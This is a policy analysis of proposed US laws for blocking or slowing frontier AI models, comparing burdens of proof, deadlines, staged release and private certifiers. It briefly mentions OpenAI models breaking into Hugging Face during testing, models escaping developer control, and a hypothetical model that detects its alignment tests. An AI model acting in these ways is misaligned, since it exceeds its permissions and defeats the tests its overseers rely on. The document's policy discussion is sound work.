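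A developer can meet a duty to design with a goal by pursuing the goal sensibly, even if it fails to reach it. The blocking power concerns the model itself rather than the developer's conduct, so a developer might satisfy the duty of care and still have its model blocked, much as a careful company could have broken SB 1047 by misjudging the risk. The senators could avoid this by allowing a block only where the developer had been careless, but then nobody could stop a dangerous model from a careful company.

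The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz had said the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats, which would leave out a model that was dangerous because it might escape control. The draft would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text when Reuters reported on the talks.

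### Shutdowns ordered by Homeland Security

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give blocking power to a different department, Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the department would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

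The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and at least one of them was unreleased, so the bill might not have applied to the incident its sponsors were responding to.

This bill and the July FRONTIER Act would conflict if Congress passed both without amending one. Homeland Security could order a shutdown under this bill, but under the FRONTIER Act only the Commerce Secretary could act against an imminent catastrophic risk.

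### Anthropic's draft

Blocking a model would be harder under Anthropic's proposal than under any of the others. Politico published the leaked draft on 16 October 2026, after the company had been circulating it to lawmakers. Covered developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would review these developers regularly and tell Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill.

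To block a model, Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Going by this summary, a model that could help terrorists make a chemical weapon would not qualify, although it could under the July FRONTIER Act.

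The figures also appear in California's SB 53, where they determine which risks a developer has to write about. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that harm on that scale was a near-term danger. Baker Botts notes that no recently disclosed incident at a leading AI company had caused that much harm. Commerce could act before one occurred, but it would have to rely on predictions about an event with no precedent.

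Commerce would have to petition a federal court in Washington, DC, for the order rather than issue it itself. It would also have to set out a detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had said. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators.

That phrase could decide many cases. Suppose some respectable experts think a model's risk is far too high and others think it is negligible. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could side with the first group and would probably win in court by explaining why, because the judge would only ask whether the decision was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to choose between the experts, and the government would lose if neither group was more convincing. Even METR's specialist reviewers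 gave only a best guess about the risk from Anthropic's July models.

The model would presumably stay in use during the case unless the judge granted a temporary order blocking it. A late decision could still prevent further harm if the model ran on the company's own servers, but it would achieve very little if the developer had published the weights in the meantime.

The draft also tells the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would hear about that danger anyway, because Commerce has to prove it before the court can grant an order. But a court that mentioned only the harm of blocking the model in its final weighing could more easily justify refusing the order.

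Critics also attacked the evaluators' independence. Unlike FRONTIER's verifiers, who need a licence, the evaluators in Anthropic's proposal could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for them or to define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

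### Would it make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now?

Calvin thinks the draft would probably make a court order restricting a frontier model harder to get than it is under existing law. Every federal agency except Commerce would lose the power to suspend a model. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act, the draft would also prevent state legislatures and state courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Arkansas's request for a halt to testing and the broadest parts of Florida's motion would probably fail under the draft.

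Calvin is right about the number of ways to block a model. It is less clear how useful they are today, because Commerce's use of export controls rested on doubtful legal authority and no court is known to have granted the states' broadest requests. Anthropic would replace several uncertain powers with one that is clear but slow. In an emergency, the government would probably prefer the uncertain powers, since its export-control letter took Fable 5 offline within hours.

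That episode also explains why Anthropic might want a judge involved, since the draft would have required officials to produce evidence before anyone lost access. Hashim calls the draft the work of a company trying to protect itself after a "capricious" executive branch targeted it. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

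Congress could protect developers from arbitrary orders without making the government win a full case first. The July FRONTIER Act does this by letting the Secretary act immediately but requiring reasons, a hearing and a time limit. Its main flaw for developers is the 45-day period without court involvement, which legislators could shorten.

Anthropic partly accepted the criticism. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim also found that the draft improved on FRONTIER in some areas, including its rules on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

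### Limits on speed

Some proposals would restrict how quickly developers make models more capable, whether or not any particular model is dangerous enough to block. They address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. If this process became fast enough, developers might replace each model before its safety testing was finished.

Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could require a company to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. A limit on inputs might cap the computing power a company uses to train its next model. CAISI could also require a stated level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

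Limits on inputs are easier to check, because inspectors can measure computing power more reliably than capabilities. But a company that found a more efficient training method could make a much more capable model within the same limit. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly, but it would depend on tests that models may recognise, and a developer would not know how capable a model was until after training.

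CAISI would largely decide how strict the limits are. A generous limit would only slow a company down, while a limit close to zero would stop it from developing anything better. The sponsors could prevent such a stop by writing a minimum permitted rate of growth into the law, but this would weaken the power when regulators might need it most.

Dario Amodei proposed a simpler restriction on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop a more advanced one. The company could presumably still sell the new model during that time, so this part of the plan restricts development, not release.

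A required waiting period would slow development most when AI was speeding up research the most. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can build its successor in 60 days. Without a wait, a company could produce about six generations a year. With a 90-day wait, each generation would take 150 days, and the company could produce only two or three a year. If building a successor took 300 days, the same wait would reduce the pace by less than a quarter. The real slowdown would be smaller because older models could keep working during the wait.

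The advantage of a fixed wait is that nobody has to prove a model safe or dangerous. But the wait ends on schedule whatever the developer has learned, so someone must also have the power to block the model. Legislators would have to decide how much better a model must be before the wait applies, or companies could avoid it by making many small improvements. They would also need to stop one company from using a competitor's newly released model for the same research during the wait.

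Amodei's outline would let the government block models that failed independent tests, and would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. Companies would also have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. This goes well beyond the October draft, which gave Commerce no power to define a safe model. Amodei said Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

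Representative Greg Casar, who is sponsoring the ban on superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders, objected that slowing down isn't enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. A wait would be a poor substitute for a ban if any superintelligent system would be dangerous, however slowly a company built it. Waiting makes more sense if the extra time would let researchers find and fix problems.

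Trump's adviser David Sacks attacked the plan from the other side. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that he called it "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The charge is somewhat plausible for compulsory assessments and resident evaluators, because Anthropic can afford them more easily than a smaller rival could. Anthropic also already does much of what it wants the law to require. The charge is weaker for the waiting period, which would hurt the leading developers most and give everyone behind them time to catch up.

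### Can any of this pass?

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the July FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a bill that might include it. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That should help bills that preserve stronger state laws. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A Democratic bill would therefore need Republican votes and the signature of the president, who said in September that the country would not be putting on the brakes.

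The administration has kept making demands without a new statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

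## Which features of a rule decide whether it works as a ban?

Under any rule that lets an official stop a model, the official may stop one that would have done no harm or let through one that causes a disaster. Making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common. Details such as who has to prove what, and what happens when a deadline passes, matter more to whether a rule works as a ban than whether it is worded as a duty of care or a prohibition.

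### What the two mistakes cost

Suppose that stopping a model for 90 days costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, and gives the developer time to fix a flaw that could otherwise cause $100 billion of harm. These figures are invented. If *p* is the chance that the unfixed flaw leads to the harm, the stop is worthwhile when

*p* × $100 billion > $1 billion

which means when *p* is above 1%. This is the Hand formula, with delay as the precaution.

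A stricter standard of proof could require a regulator to prove that harm is more likely than not before blocking the model, or require the developer to prove that the risk is below one in a million before releasing it.

| Chance of harm | Expected loss | Weighing the costs | Regulator must prove harm more likely than not | Developer must prove risk below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60 billion | Block | Block | Block |
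| 10% | $10 billion | Block | Release | Block |
| 0.1% | $100 million | Release | Release | Block |
| 1 in 2 million | $50,000 | Release | Release | Release, if the developer can prove it |

The regulator in this example would block far too late. Courts use the more-likely-than-not standard in most civil cases, where a mistake against either side does about the same harm. Here one mistake does 100 times as much harm as the other.

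The developer might never release anything. Showing that the risk was below one in a million would take about 3 million comparable releases without a disaster, according to the rule of thumb for events that have not happened yet.

The worst mistakes under the two standards differ greatly in cost. Releasing a model with a 49% chance of harm has an expected cost of $49 billion, while a needless stop costs $1 billion. Needless stops, one after another, would take about 12 years to cost as much as that release, but a rule that stopped ten harmless models at a time would reach the same total in a little over a year.

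The 1% threshold also depends on the developer finding and fixing the flaw within the 90 days. If the chance of that is only 50%, the threshold rises to 2%. If the developer learns nothing, the stop mostly postpones the harm.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose a law lets a regulator block a model when its risk exceeds 1%, and half the credible experts put the risk at 0.1% and half at 5%. The regulator would probably fail to prove that the risk is above 1%, and the developer would probably fail to prove that it is below 1%. The model will therefore probably go on sale if the regulator bears the burden of proof, and stay off the market if the developer does.

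What the regulator has to prove matters even more. Showing that a disaster will probably happen is very hard, much harder than showing that there is probably at least a 1% risk of one. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed letting governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Under that wording a regulator would have to prove only a risk, so it could block a model long before harm became likely. But one judge might think a 1% risk significant and another might want 20%. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by putting a figure in the law, such as 2%. Nobody could measure a model's risk against it precisely, but judges would at least know how much risk was enough.

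Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes some sense because the developer holds most of the evidence, but it may then have to prove something nobody can prove. A legislature could split the burden. The developer would have to hand over its test results, incident logs and safety case, and would lose if it withheld evidence. The regulator would then have to show from that evidence that the risk is too high.

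The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, also requires the Commerce Secretary to give the developer, at a hearing, all the information behind an emergency order. Before making the finding needed for a final order, the Secretary must apply any relevant test methods the Secretary has published. This second requirement makes it harder for officials to invent a standard for one company, but it has no effect if the Secretary hasn't published any relevant methods.

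### Deadlines, and what silence means

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, as the Institute for Security and Technology explains. CAISI couldn't block a release even if it finished on time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes the blueprint as saying that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments".

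If a model is approved automatically when the agency misses its deadline, an understaffed agency can't hold up a harmless model past that date. In the 90-day example, automatic approval is a good default as long as the models still unreviewed at the deadline have, on average, less than a 1% chance of causing the harm. They may well be riskier, because the models that take longest to review are likely to be the most capable and the hardest to understand. The developer would also gain by answering the agency's questions slowly, unless the review period paused while the agency waited for answers.

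If a developer can't release a model until the agency approves it, the agency has little reason to hurry. The public will blame its officials if an approved model causes a disaster, but will rarely notice the benefits of a model that was never released, much as few patients in the 1960s knew which drugs they were missing.

A law can set different defaults for different models when the agency misses its deadline. Routine updates and models whose tests show no dangerous abilities could be approved automatically, while models that have crossed a stated capability threshold could be refused. The agency could have one short extension if it explained in writing what evidence it still lacked.

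### How a stop ends

A developer can plan around a stop if it knows what would end the stop. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's practice as de facto licensing under a framework that the administration had still not published in October. Outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covered or what a developer had to do to get one approved.

According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to lift an emergency order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the risk has passed. A developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order at any time, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. After refusing a request, the Secretary can dismiss further requests that rest on no new facts.

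The wording of an order's conditions would matter a great deal. An engineer can close the route by which a model reached the internet, but nobody knows how to finish a task such as "make the model aligned". However, a developer could meet a precise condition by closing that one route while leaving others open. Under the bill, an order must be lifted once its stated conditions are met, even if the model is still dangerous, so an official who had drafted them badly would have to find grounds for a new order. Requiring both the repair and a search for similar faults would reduce this risk.

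Unless it provides otherwise, an order blocking a model also covers any modified version of that model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This prevents a company from making a small change and selling the model under a new name. But companies often fix a model by retraining it, and the repaired version would stay blocked until the Secretary lifted the order. Companies also use the outputs of one model to train the next, so an order against a single product could delay later models.

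### Releasing in stages

A rule that allows only full release or a complete stop makes both mistakes more expensive than necessary. Suppose the developer in the 90-day example could release only to vetted customers for those 90 days. This would preserve $300 million of the $1 billion in benefits and carry a tenth of the risk. The limited release would then be the best choice when the chance of harm was between about 0.8% and 3%, and a complete stop would be worthwhile only above 3%, instead of 1%.

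Partial orders under the July FRONTIER Act would allow this. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) takes a lighter approach. It would require developers that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier research over three years to publish their criteria for stopping training or release, and to explain how they widen access as safeguards prove adequate. Each company would write its own criteria, so the limits might range from strict to almost none, depending on how cautious the company is.

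Success with vetted customers is weak evidence about misuse, since the vetting is meant to exclude criminals. It is better evidence of whether the model behaves well when doing real work. Limited release also gives the chosen companies a head start over their competitors, and officials who approve customers one by one could favour their friends. A release stage without an end date is a ban for everyone outside it. Legislators could avoid this by making the next stage begin on a fixed date unless the regulator gives reasons for delaying it.

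### Standards that change

Rules on AI go out of date quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many legal thresholds based on computing power would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability late in training. A fixed threshold can also become too strict for small developers as computing gets cheaper. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, partly because developers now change their models almost weekly.

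The July FRONTIER Act would have an official review the rules for safety frameworks every year and the computing and revenue thresholds every two years. The official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That protects small developers, but it also stops the official from extending the law to an efficient new model that turns out to be dangerous. A change in the thresholds would take at least 180 days to come into force, by which time developers might have released another generation of models.

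Giving officials more freedom creates other problems. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that when a body updates its own standards, the most technically capable party it deals with can always influence it, and that party will usually be a developer. An unfriendly official could also tighten a standard just before a particular company's launch. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain their decision, which limits both risks but takes time.

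A legislature could fix the acceptable level of risk and the burden of proof in the statute and let the agency revise only the tests. If new tests applied only to models not yet under review, developers would avoid the repeated rework that made American reactors expensive. Tests for newly discovered dangers would have to be an exception.

### Safe harbours and private certifiers

Uncertain liability can stop a cautious developer even when no regulator objects. Ball's 2025 framework would address this with a safe harbour. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that voluntarily joined and earned a certificate would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would still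 be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and harmed someone.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network, noting that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He argues that people can misuse intelligence in so many ways that almost any harm is foreseeable, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Open-weight developers would be especially exposed, because a court could always say they would have protected the model better by keeping it on their own servers.

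The telephone comparison is not very convincing for catastrophic misuse, because a model might supply expertise that a criminal lacks, while a phone line only carries the criminal's message. The argument about uncertainty is better, because under certification a developer knows in advance what it has to do. The drawback is that victims would get nothing from a certified developer that had been careless but not grossly careless.

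The main objection is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. Something similar happened with credit rating agencies. Bond issuers choose and pay them, and they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. To address this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid lax certifiers, because they could lose their protection after an accident at a competitor that used the same one.

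This threat would be weakest if most frontier developers used the same lax certifier, which is also when it would be most needed. There are only a handful of these developers, and revoking that certifier's licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might well hesitate. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument meant for serious misconduct, so ordinary leniency would probably go unpunished.

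The July FRONTIER Act relies on a similar threat. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. But nobody could sue it over a catastrophe unless it had committed wilful misconduct. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, praised the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases and called for competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Given that immunity, their accountability would depend almost entirely on the official who issues the licences.

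A single certifier would prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient one. But if it were too strict, a developer it refused could not apply elsewhere, and if certification were also compulsory, the refusal would amount to a ban. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

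Ball suggests a compromise that suits catastrophic risk better. The full safe harbour could apply only to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of damage. For larger incidents, a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise. Developers would then be fairly safe from everyday claims but could still be held liable for a disaster.

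### Would development just move abroad?

Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's SI Force, said in October 2026 that there was "no magical kill switch", because adversaries would keep advancing if the United States slowed down (MeriTalk). If he is right, stopping a model in one country would give up its benefits without preventing all the harm.

The 90-day example shows roughly how much this matters. If there were an even chance that a foreign model would cause the same harm anyway, the American stop would prevent only half the expected loss, and the threshold for blocking would rise from 1% to 2%. If the chance were 90%, the threshold would rise to 10%. The objection makes some stops harder to justify but doesn't rule them out. It is also weaker for loss of control, where each model adds its own risk.

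How long a stop lasts also matters, because a leading company can survive a short delay more easily than an indefinite ban. A company can't easily escape a country's rules by moving abroad, because the country can apply them to anyone who sells there, as the EU does, and because advanced chips are subject to export controls. Ball thinks American export controls have worked reasonably well against China so far, but expects China to develop its own supply of chips eventually.

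Rivals can also agree on limits. In September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to WLRN, so competitors may prefer to slow down if everyone else does. But their statements were not binding, no Chinese company was among them, and President Trump dismissed the idea. Companies would probably also need government approval for a formal agreement, since Ball warns that even sharing safety research could break antitrust law.

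Ball sees no present path to an agreement between governments. The United States and China are in a wider struggle, and he doubts that anyone could police the uses of AI without global surveillance. But an agreement could cover only the training of the largest models, and inspectors would then need to watch big data centres rather than what people do with AI. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on them.

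Until there is such an agreement, a country could pass a law whose strictest limits take effect only when its main rivals adopt similar ones. It could still stop a particular model that has a flaw without waiting for them.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a new model finds weaknesses in widely used software and writes working attacks on them. It passes most of its alignment tests but often detects that it is being tested, so the results are inconclusive. Half the credible experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 0.2%, and the other half put it at 4%. The costs and the option of a limited release are the same as before.

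**Reasonable care.** The average estimate is 2.1%, which is in the range where a limited release is best. A careful developer would give the model to vetted security teams, who could use it to repair software before criminals had anything comparable. The developer would also restrict the model's access to the company's network and look for better alignment tests. A less careful developer might rely on the 0.2% estimate and release the model to everyone. If the law allowed action only after an injury, nobody could stop the release, and a court would decide years later whether it had been reasonable.

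A prior approval rule keeps a model off the market while the regulator examines it. If the developer has to prove that the model is aligned, it will fail because no existing test can settle the question, and the model may be obsolete before anyone invents one. If the regulator can approve a limited release and set conditions for widening it, the rule could have much the same effect as a duty of reasonable care. A law that required approval only for release would not restrict the developer's internal use of the model during the review.

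**A court order on proof of imminent harm.** The developer can start selling the model immediately. The government can show that the model is very good at hacking, but it has no evidence that anyone is preparing an attack, and half the experts think a disaster is very unlikely. A judge would probably refuse the order. Suppose criminals then get past the model's safeguards and use it to shut down several hospitals. The government would then have its proof, and the judge might block the model within days. This could prevent further attacks through the company's service, but it wouldn't undo the harm to patients in those hospitals.
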